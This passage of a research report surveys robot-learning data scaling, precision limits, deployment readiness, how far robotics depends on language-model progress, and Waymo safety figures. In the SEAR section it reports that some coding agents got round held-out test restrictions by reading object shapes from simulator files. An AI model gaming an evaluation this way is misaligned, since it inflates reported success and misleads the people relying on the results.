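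These objections make 100,000 years a poor estimate of how much data robots need, but there is still a shortage. Language model developers found most of their text already written, whereas someone has to make nearly every robot recording on purpose. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then having them collect data as they work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots and stands to gain from this approach.

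### How success grows with more recordings

Wu and colleagues pretrained versions of LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of teleoperated data and tested each version on 25 real tasks. Both the success rate and a score for partial progress rose with more data, with no sign of levelling off, and the trend was broadly similar on three types of robot.

The final model still succeeded only 17% of the time on the full set of 100 tasks, and completed 35% of the steps on average, even after seeing 130 demonstrations of each task. The best competing model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded 13% of the time. On one of the robots, LingBot-VLA succeeded at one task on every attempt and never succeeded at many others, so the average is a poor guide to performance on any particular task.

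Xiaomi's experiment gives clearer numbers. The team pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of handheld recordings, gave each version the same post-training, and tested it on four tasks: putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robots had practised these tasks, but in other rooms and with other objects.

| Handheld recordings used in pretraining | Success | Failure |
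|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

From 2,500 hours on, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining failures. If that continued, 100,000 hours would raise the success rate to about 85%. Reaching 99% would take around 800 million hours, or some 90,000 years of continuous recording. This is close to Goldberg's figure only by coincidence, and three points from four tasks are too few to support such a long extrapolation. But the calculation shows that collecting more of the same recordings would be a very slow way to make robots dependable.

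Xiaomi stopped this comparison at 20,000 hours of data because it lacked the computing power to run it on all 100,000. The paper shows that a company can gather that much data, but it doesn't show how much the remaining 80,000 hours helped.

Larger models and training on the specific task also reduce failures. Success rose from 61% with a 2-billion-parameter model to 75% with 5 billion parameters and 79% with 10 billion. After training on an average of less than ten hours of recordings per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four new tasks, including refilling a printer with paper, compared with 40% for π0.5. Each model had only ten attempts per task, but a gap that large is unlikely to be pure chance.

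### Why similar recordings act like repeated ones

A developer who is short of data can train on the same recordings several times, but each pass teaches the model less. Astribot's team fitted this effect with a formula that other researchers had developed for language models:

L = B / D′^β + E

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

L is the error on held-out recordings, and E is the lowest value it can reach. B and β set how quickly the error falls as data grows. U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times the model sees it again, and R* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. D′ is the effective amount of data. If a company has 100 hours of recordings and R* is 5, five repetitions make the recordings worth about 416 hours of fresh data, and 20 make them worth about 591, with a limit of 600 however many times they are repeated.

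The formula's predictions closely matched the errors Astribot measured. Xiaomi's results fit the same pattern. When Xiaomi trained its model on only 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error on held-out recordings fell and then rose, a sign that the model had begun to memorise. With 10,000 hours or more, the error kept falling.

New recordings can behave like repeated ones if they are too similar. Someone who records 200 demonstrations in one kitchen captures the same counter, lighting and cups 200 times. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a group of n related ones is worth when estimating an average:

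effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two observations. If ρ is 0.5, 200 demonstrations from one kitchen provide about as much information as two independent ones, and recording 2,000 would hardly change that. Ten demonstrations from each of 20 unrelated kitchens are equivalent to about 36 independent ones. These numbers only illustrate why a company can double its hours of data and gain little, since training a policy is different from estimating an average.

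Astribot saw a mild version of the problem when policies trained on the original pictures did badly after the lighting or camera angle changed. Training on artificially altered pictures made the policies more robust. Such alterations can imitate different lighting but can't show the robot a kind of drawer that nobody has recorded.

### Falling loss and the cost of precision

Robot developers track how far a model's predicted movements are from those a person made, much as language model developers track log-perplexity. A lower average error is a good sign, but it may not make the robot more reliable, because the average counts every moment equally and success often depends on a few moments.

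In a ten-second task recorded at 30 frames a second, one policy might be 1 mm off in every frame, while another is perfect except in five frames, when it is 5 mm off. The mean squared error is 1.0 mm² for the first policy and 0.42 mm² for the second. But if a peg enters a hole with 4 mm to spare during those five frames, the second policy fails and the first succeeds.

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of error did not reliably track success, so they counted successes instead. In Xiaomi's tests, as with Meta's RoboJEPA, lower error did go with higher success, though not in proportion. Model size affected the error less than the amount of data did, yet success at putting away shoes rose from 58% for the smallest model to 92% for the largest.

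Xu and colleagues also measured how many demonstrations a robot needs as a task becomes more exacting. They trained a simulated arm to insert a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them from 10 mm down to 4 mm. The results fitted the curve

log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations, P is the clearance in millimetres, and m and n are fitted constants. The constant c is the tightest clearance the system could reach with unlimited data, which was 2.35 mm in the main experiment. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows even faster. (The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but its fitted constants are consistent with one another only for base 2.)

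| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

These numbers are calculated from the fitted constants. The training runs used a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so the largest entries are extrapolations and could be far off. All the tests were in simulation. The general pattern is still plausible, and if it holds, collecting more demonstrations will probably not be enough to reach factory precision.

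The limit c, however, depends on the robot's cameras and the demonstrations it learns from. Removing the wrist camera raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 mm, while better demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator program made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 mm. Xu and colleagues replaced it with one that pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, and they trained only on its successes. The direct movements were easier to imitate because similar camera images were no longer paired with different actions. A better camera or clearer demonstrations can therefore help more than millions of extra recordings.

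### What robots do outside demonstrations

Rivière and Denain used evidence available in February 2026 to place each robot task in one of five stages, from early research to production deployment. They considered only robots that see, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which repeat a fixed script or follow a remote operator. The table covers the industrial and household tasks they assessed.

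| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | Transfer to new objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to a person's | Thousands of object types, in prepared warehouses |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% in a one-hour demonstration | 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Full task not attempted | 27 seconds per easily reached plug | Not shown |
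| Inserting keys, earphones or laces | Significant limits in lab | From about 40% to 83%, or unclear | 3 to 5 times slower | Not shown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Fragments only | No full attempt | Not shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | About 5 times slower for towels, 10 or more for jeans | New homes and items |
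| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow | New homes and items |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Separate parts only | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | New homes for some parts |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills and wets the leaves | Within 2 times | Not shown |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag | About 10 times slower | Very limited |
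| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Fragments only | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | Not shown |

Robots do best where a company can arrange the workplace around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, works in an area closed to people. It picks items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage, and calls for help when it cannot handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than a person, but an employee must first move it into position. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims that its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. That would be impressive if outsiders confirmed it, because loose cables twist and sag.

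How well a robot does laundry depends heavily on the task. DYNA Robotics' robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help. In a commercial laundry, its robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed inspection. Those towels were simple and nearly identical, whereas a household's laundry might include an inside-out T-shirt, which took Physical Intelligence's robot about 20 times as long as a person.

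Rivière and Denain consider speed a lesser problem, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. DYNA's robot folds napkins at about 60% of human speed, so in 20 hours it could do 12 hours of a person's work. The argument is weaker for Figure's package sorter, which works at a quarter of human speed and would replace only five hours of a person's work, less than a normal shift. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can be out while the robot works.

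Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and Figure's humanoid about $130,000, while 1X offers its Neo home robot for $20,000 or $500 a month. Rivière and Denain think a $20,000 robot that cleaned and folded laundry with over 90% reliability would find a large market. It would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner who charges $175 a visit. No robot in their review could do that range of work.

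They regard transfer to new tasks and places as the main obstacle, ahead of speed and price, because most companies show robots doing practised tasks in familiar places. Physical Intelligence has the best evidence of transfer. It trained a tidying robot on recordings from about 104 homes, and in new homes the robot did nearly as well as one trained in those homes. Its laundry robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But a nearly full dishwasher or dried food on a plate may be harder for a robot to handle than a new room, and companies have hardly tested such changes.

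Robots that only have to move around are further along than robots that handle objects. Wheeled robots and drones deliver food in parts of several cities, and underwater robots inspect pipes and cables commercially. A 10 cm error rarely matters when a robot is crossing a room, but it always matters when the robot is grasping a glass. Self-driving cars can also tolerate small position errors, although their mistakes can be far more serious.

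Broader tests published since then have found high failure rates. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index. That figure is compatible with 95% success at folding T-shirts, because a company chooses which skill to demonstrate, while a broad test includes tasks nobody has prepared for. LingBot-VLA had a similar failure rate of 83% on 100 real tasks.

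Newer models can work for longer without help. Xiaomi's robot packed a suitcase on its own, which took over ten minutes and required it to move around a room, though a single success on video doesn't show how often it would succeed. Adding a language model as a supervisor has had mixed results so far. Anthropic found that a vision-language-action model generally did worse under supervision than alone, but the strongest supervisors helped with tasks it couldn't do by itself.

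Progress in robotics is hard to compare from year to year because every test needs a robot or a good simulation, and someone to reset the scene. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also describes early signs of cheating. RoboArena ranks policies by having volunteers compare them in pairs, and some volunteer teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Robotics has no measure as well established as METR's time horizons, so a slowdown could be harder to notice there than in language models.

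### Robotics' own possible ceilings

The supply of varied recordings is the most likely limit. Companies can pay for more hours of recording, but they need new situations, and unusual ones are slow to collect because they are rare. In RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 80% of attempts at single skills it had practised, 57% at practised combinations and 32% at new combinations. If robots can't learn to combine skills, someone will have to record every combination that matters, and there are far too many. A model that combined skills well would need much less data, so the limit depends on methods as much as on money.

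Hands and other hardware could limit robots even if the software were excellent. Wu and colleagues tested robots with simple two-jawed grippers, bolted in place at a table. Such a gripper can lift a cup but is badly suited to turning a screw between the fingertips. More capable hands have more joints to control and more parts that can break. Energy is another constraint. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground.

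New hardware also makes old recordings less useful. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model succeeded 14% of the time on one robot and only 3% to 6% on the other three. The researchers attribute the difference to the large amount of data from that robot in the model's pretraining. A company that introduces a much better robot hand may therefore have to redo many of its recordings. Language model developers don't have this problem, because they can train on the same text with new chips.

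Reliability may prove the hardest limit to overcome, because a robot's value depends largely on the last few failures, which are the most difficult to remove. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 300 picks an hour and a worker needs two minutes to deal with each failure. At 95% reliability, failures take up 30 minutes of every hour, so one worker can look after two robots. At 99% the same worker can look after ten, and at 99.9% a hundred. If failures fell by a fifth with each doubling of data, as in Xiaomi's trend, going from 95% to 99% would take roughly 200 times as many recordings, and going from 99% to 99.9% would take about 2,000 times as many again.

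Warehouse operators can avoid some of this by simplifying the task, removing awkward items or redesigning the shelves. In a private home, the owner won't redesign the shelves and no worker is standing by. The maker would have to pay people to take over remotely or leave the owner to clear up what the robot dropped. Loki Robotics paid for remote help in many unusual cases when its cleaning robots worked in offices and on campuses. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, emphasizes reliability and long-term deployment, including the transfer of skills from simulation to real machines.

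## How much robotics depends on better language models

If language models stopped improving, companies could still run the existing ones, and a robot maker that had downloaded an open-weight model could keep training it on new recordings. How much a plateau would hold back robotics therefore depends on whether robots need language models that keep improving or only ones that reach a certain level of ability.

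A robot that clears tables may have both threshold and continuing needs for better language models. Recognising a mug and connecting it with the word "mug" is a threshold need, because once the robot's model does this every time, a better model adds nothing. The robot also has to judge whether someone is coming back for a half-full glass beside an open laptop. If models often get this wrong, it is a continuing need, because each improvement prevents some mistakes, and a plateau would leave the robot no better at it.

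### Swapping the model inside a robot policy

If robots strongly depended on continued progress in language models, putting a better vision-language model inside a robot policy should make the robot more successful. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with nine open models: six versions of Alibaba's Qwen, two of Google's PaliGemma, and Microsoft's Kosmos-2.

The researchers turned each model into a policy in the same way. They added a token after the camera image and the instruction, which gathers information from everything before it. A small network converts the model's output for that token into a sequence of movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters. They then trained the whole model on robot recordings, giving every model the same single camera image and no joint positions, so that differences in success would come mainly from the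 vision-language model.

They tested the policies in three simulated environments. In Calvin, a policy trains on three versions of a tabletop scene, then attempts five tasks in a row in a fourth version that looks different. In Simpler, it trains on recordings from a real robot and attempts four tasks in simulation, such as stacking a cube. In Libero, it attempts ten long tasks.

| Vision-language model | Policy's parameters (billions) | Calvin, tasks completed out of 5 | Simpler, success | Libero, success |
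|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60% | 55% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 | 3.51 | 55% | 44% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.41 | 57% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.8 | 3.86 | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 45% | 47% |

Zhang and colleagues compared these results with each model's scores on general tests, mostly questions about pictures. The correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.84 for Calvin, −0.36 for Simpler and −0.19 for Libero. With only nine models, chance is an unlikely explanation only if r is above about 0.67 or below about −0.67, so the two negative values are best read as showing no clear relationship.

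The Calvin correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes mostly from the gap between Qwen and the other models. Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model did best. PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 had results on only a few of the general tests, so the researchers lowered their averages to make them comparable, and the size of that adjustment affects the correlation.

Nobody has established why Calvin differs from the other two. Plausibly, it's because Calvin puts the policy in an unfamiliar-looking scene, where broad training on pictures should help. Stacking a cube in Simpler depends more on exact placement. Seven of the nine models never did it, while Kosmos-2, designed to link words to precise places in a picture, succeeded 29% of the time. Chance may also have affected the comparison, since each Simpler score comes from only 96 trials.

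In *Sensorimotor Alignment*, Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a measure that predicts success in Simpler better than question-answering scores do. For each robot recording, they listed the ten others that the vision-language model represented most similarly and the ten with the most similar arm movements. A score based on the overlap between the lists correlated with later success at r = 0.68 across eight of the nine models, while question-answering scores correlated at −0.15. Eight models is a small sample, and Xie and colleagues have not shown that raising the overlap improves a policy. But two scenes can look alike and still require different movements, and question-answering tests don't measure whether a model can distinguish scenes by the movements they require.

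Robots still need vision-language models. When Zhang and colleagues trained three of the same networks from random starting values, Calvin scores fell from 3.5–4.1 to 1.1–1.8, and average success in Simpler fell from 50% to 16%. General training on pictures and text helped a great deal, but larger or higher-scoring models brought no consistent further gain, as one would expect if robots need only a certain level of ability from these models.

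Much of the remaining difficulty was in the vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. When the researchers kept it fixed during robot training, the Qwen2.5-VL 7B policy dropped from 4.06 to 2.82 in Calvin, well below the smaller 3B model with a trainable encoder. Keeping the numbers that represent words fixed made little difference. The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL 4B's encoder on recorded movements and then kept it fixed, which raised success in Simpler from 28% to 46%. A robot maker can do this with an existing model. Training models to answer questions about robot scenes was less useful. One such training program improved a model's score on the program's own test by 60% but slightly lowered the model's score in Calvin.

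Better language models may still be useful to robots. Success in Simpler was about 11 points higher with Qwen3-VL 8B than with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which may be a real benefit of the newer generation. The tasks also involved simple instructions, such as picking up a carrot, which leave a better language model little opportunity to help. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about planning, though it is good evidence about movement skills.

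### A comparison on real robots

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, compared three vision-language models on real robots while choosing one for their own policy.

| Vision-language model | Policy's parameters (billions) | Clearing a desk | Picking fruit | Folding a shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.5 | 50% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 5 | 60% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 8.5 | 100% | 92% | 0% |

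PaliGemma 2, the oldest and smallest model, was the only one to fold a shirt, and the team chose it. The researchers caution that this was not a controlled study of model size. The models used images of different resolutions, and Gemma 4's desk test covered a limited range of positions. The researchers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per task, so a 30% success rate may mean as few as three successes. The results show that a newer and larger model doesn't automatically make a better robot, but they don't show that PaliGemma 2 is generally best.

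Changes elsewhere in the system, which didn't require a better language model, made differences at least as large. With PaliGemma 2, giving the part that generates movements access only to the vision-language model's last layer cut success at picking fruit from 88% to 40%. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues gave a policy a picture of the expected result and an estimate of progress, both from a world model, and its success at wrapping a gift rose from 0% to 80%. More robot recordings also helped, especially with folding clothes.

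### Language models at the controls

A language model can also control a robot without being trained on the robot's movements, and newer models have done this better. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on controlling simulated arms, four-legged robots and a humanoid, as well as a real four-legged robot. On a composite score covering most of the simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4 reached 0.115 and the later Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.389.

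The models remained poor at low-level control. When they chose each movement of an arm themselves, they completed 0% to 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. They were also far too slow to control a legged robot in real time, which would take about 83 commands a second. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command. Faster chips could narrow the speed gap even if models stopped getting smarter.

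The models did better at high-level control. In 11 navigation tasks, a model set the four-legged robot's direction while a ready-made policy moved its legs. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40. Progress was uneven, with little overall change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. On the real robot, every model failed to complete a loop around an office corridor using vision alone, usually because it lost track of the robot's position.

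A simple tool sometimes helped more than a new generation of models. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper's camera image to identify the object at a given point and measure its distance. On ten arm tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Even if language models plateau, engineers could keep adding such tools to existing ones.

The strongest sign that robotics still needs better language models came when language models supervised a vision-language-action model, accepting or replacing the movements it proposed. On familiar tasks, Mythos Preview replaced its movements too often and did worse than two older Claude models. But on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never complete alone, only Mythos Preview succeeded a substantial part of the time.

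*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) includes human scores for comparison, which Berman and colleagues do not give. Sharrock and Petersson's team at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real-world jobs, asked language models to deliver butter in a home or office setting using a wheeled robot. The robot had no arms, so the test measured planning and judgment, not grasping. For the human scores, three people steered the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the layout.

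| Task | Best result by any language model | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

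Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the models, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, GPT-5 30% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. Each model had only five attempts per task, so the top two were one success apart. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning, which the researchers attribute to luck.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are more useful for showing what kind of help robots need than for measuring what language models can do now. A programmer could fix one of the failures with a rule that the robot must not leave before someone confirms taking the butter. It is harder to write a rule for noticing that a person isn't where the map puts them, and a better model might well help with that.

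Greater general intelligence may not by itself give a robot the skills it needs. Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter* describes a robot that can solve mathematics questions nobody at the company can, but keeps driving off the stairs when someone asks it to clean the office. Further progress in mathematics might do little for that robot, so a plateau in mathematics might not slow its improvement much.

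Sharrock and colleagues think that robots' need for better planners will grow. Robotics companies currently use small language models for planning because poor movement skills limit their robots more than poor planning does. A robot that can't reliably load a dishwasher gains little from a better plan for cleaning the kitchen. As movement skills improve, planning mistakes will cause a larger share of failures.

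### Michael's argument for stronger coupling

Amelia Michael makes a broader version of this prediction on her blog, ameliakmichael. She accepts that robotics depends only weakly on better language models today. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion, both far less capable than the best models available. Once such a model can understand a command and identify the objects, she argues, further advances in language or image understanding don't necessarily improve the robot's movements. New releases of leading language models therefore tend to have little effect on robotics. She mentions one exception, Waddle Labs, a start-up that has language models control robots by writing code or calling smaller robot policies.

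Michael thinks that coupling could become strong once language models pass some higher level of ability. They might control robots directly or, more plausibly at first, make the decisions while smaller policies handle the movements. They might also help people train far better robot policies, in three ways:

- **Building simulations.** An advanced model might work out the friction and contact forces that simulators now get wrong, so that companies could train policies with little or no practice on real robots.
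- **Using existing video.** It might infer the actions behind ordinary footage and so turn a huge supply of video into training data.
- **Inventing methods.** It might find network designs or ways of generating data that need much less experience of the physical world.

Any of these could let robotics advance without the slow collection of recordings. Forecasts that extrapolate from today's data would then be too pessimistic, and robotics might improve suddenly soon after a new language model is released. If language models plateaued just below the ability needed, that jump would not happen, although robot makers that rely on their own recordings might be little affected.

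Michael acknowledges that robots may need data that people can only collect slowly. Coding agents have not yet dramatically accelerated robotics, which she sees as possible evidence for this. She adds that robot policies may become very good with the current method before language models can transform that method.

Her argument is weakest in not specifying how capable a model would have to be. Some of the missing information may also not be in the data. A video of a hand lifting a box isn't enough to determine the box's weight, however clever the viewer. A model could get around this by training a policy on boxes of many weights, but it would still need real-world tests to check whether the range was right.

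### What coding agents have done for robotics in 2026

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on whether better language models now help robots. The October study at Luma AI covered seven language models, 330 simulated tasks and five tasks on a real pair of robot arms. A model, acting as an agent, writes a control program, runs it, looks at what went wrong and revises it. It can save working routines in a library for later tasks. The final programs usually contained no trained robot policy, so this approach is very different from a vision-language-action model.

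The strongest model did best in all five groups of simulated tasks, and the gaps between models widened as the tasks became harder, which suggests that robotics still needs better language models. On the real arms, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41% when it wrote the program in advance and 88% when it chose each command during the task. However, choosing each command took a median of 12.8 minutes per attempt, compared with 3.8 minutes for a finished program.

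The libraries are one way robots could keep improving with the same language model. On the hardest group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 47% of the time without a library and 61% with one written by another model, but its own library did not help. Across all the models, a library added an average of 12 percentage points on tasks where a model already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time, but only 3 points where it succeeded less often. After a plateau, agents could therefore become more reliable at moderately difficult tasks by accumulating code, but they would improve much less at tasks that current models nearly always fail.

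Wang and colleagues used final tests that the agents had not seen, but some agents got around the restrictions, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files. On the real arms, the agents succeeded more often during practice than in new scenes that people had arranged. So the results are strong evidence that the choice of language model matters to this approach, but not that the approach is ready to replace trained policies.

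Other work covers smaller parts of Michael's argument. In *RoboBuilder* (November 2026), four coding agents designed robots and proposed changes to the simulator, and the system accepted those changes only after an automatic check. This is an early form of her simulation route, although people still built the robots and judged the results from videos. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that ran simulated experiments on four-legged walking using four graphics processors. Much of its work was engineering, such as dealing with the simulator's start-up problems.

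According to *Nautilus* (2026), however, even strong coding agents still often fail to reproduce robot-learning results from start to finish, partly because general-purpose agents lack practical knowledge of robotics. *SimEX* (2026), done partly at Amazon's robotics group FAR, notes that when an agent writes a control program without trying it on the robot, success often depends on ready-made functions for seeing, planning and grasping.

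None of these projects measures how much faster robotics as a whole is progressing. Anthropic's speed-up from using AI is a poor guide to robotics, because its experiments run on computers, while someone has to reset a real robot's table after each attempt. Michael's observation that coding agents have not transformed robotics still holds, but the 2026 results make it harder to argue that these agents can't contribute to the field.

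### What a plateau would cost

The cost can be put in numbers by letting s stand for the share of robotics' rate of progress that comes from continuing gains in language models. If the different sources of progress simply add up, a plateau removes that share:

remaining pace = 1 − s

time needed = T / (1 − s)

Here T is the time the same progress would have taken without a plateau. The next table uses five years.

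| Share s | Pace that remains | Time for five years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 6.3 years |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16.7 years |

If s is 0.2, robotics would slow slightly, and outsiders might not notice. If s is 0.7, robots would keep improving, but a company that had promised a useful home robot in five years would need almost 17 years to deliver it.

The share s describes the rate of progress, not how much of a robot's present ability comes from language models. In VLM4VLA, robot policies scored 56% to 68% lower on the Calvin benchmark without pretrained vision-language models. This drop can't be used to estimate s, because those pretrained models would still be available if language model progress plateaued.

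No study has directly measured s, the share of robotics progress that depends on better language models. Comparisons within robot policies favour a value of 0.2 or lower, since larger and newer models brought no consistent gain, while better training of the vision encoder, more recordings and a world model did. The case for 0.7 comes from robots that language models steer or program directly, especially on hard or unfamiliar tasks. Most of the leading robots that handle objects use trained policies, so 0.2 is the better guess for robotics today. If three quarters of progress came from trained policies with s at 0.2, and one quarter from robots steered or programmed by language models with s at 0.7, the overall share would be 0.325. Robotics would then keep about two thirds of its pace if language models plateaued.

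Language models could come to account for a larger share of robotics progress by speeding robotics up, even if the other sources of progress don't slow down. Suppose language model gains account for 20% of today's pace and everything else accounts for 80%. If the language model contribution grew to 70% of the total while the rest stayed constant, robotics would advance at 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7 times today's pace. If language models then plateaued, robot makers would experience a severe slowdown, but their robots would still improve at 80% of today's pace, the same as if language models plateaued today.

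Either drop could also take years. Robots with vision-language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters use only a little of what existing language models can do, mainly because larger models respond too slowly. Faster chips, or small models trained to imitate large ones, could let robot makers keep benefiting from language models long after those models stopped improving.

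## Self-driving cars, biology, weather and video

Robots that handle objects take instructions in words, so they need at least some help from language models. Programs that forecast the weather or predict the shape of a protein don't need to process language. How much a language model plateau would affect such systems depends on what data they learn from, whether they contain a language model, and what limits they would reach anyway.

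### The self-driving slump and recovery

In 2018, several companies expected to run large fleets of driverless taxis within a year or two. General Motors planned to launch a service in 2019 through its subsidiary, Cruise, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, announced plans to buy up to 82,000 cars. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. Lyft sold its unit in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road after another car knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxi work.

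OpenAI released GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT during those years, so self-driving cars were disappointing their backers while progress in language models sped up. But investment and expectations for self-driving cars fell further than the technology did. During the slump, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, the American car insurers' research institute.

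The recovery came while language models were booming. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that they could reach a million by early 2026. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in the spring of 2026, half of eWeek's projection. Weekly rides therefore grew fivefold in each of the first two years and doubled in the third.

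Growth has slowed further in California, where companies must report their rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove there between July and September carried no passenger. Ride numbers are a poor measure of progress in AI, though, because they also depend on permits, demand and the number of cars. Waymo's rides dipped in the summer after it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

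The frequency of remote help is a better measure. Waymo's staff assisted a stopped car 161,824 times in California that quarter, or about once every 206 miles, the same rate as in the quarter before. Collisions of any kind fell from 291 to 201 even though the cars drove 18% more miles. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but the cars seem to have become safer without needing help less often.

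### How safe driverless cars are

Waymo's latest safety figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a difference of 55. This implies about three such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

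The human figure is an estimate, because drivers don't report every crash to the police. According to Clubic, Waymo applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would still be about 75%, compared with 82%. Results for single cities can be much less certain. In June, Waymo (2026) reported no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it expected human drivers to have 1.2 over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

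IIHS checked Waymo's record independently, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. IIHS could not do the same analysis for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their mileage, so the evidence that self-driving has recovered comes largely from one company.

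Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car, which may be old, mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent models that had such safety features, and still found about 90% fewer injury claims. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes overall statistics because they can obscure rare failures and traffic jams. Rare failures matter for progress because rare situations are the hardest for a driving system to learn.

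### What a driving model learns from

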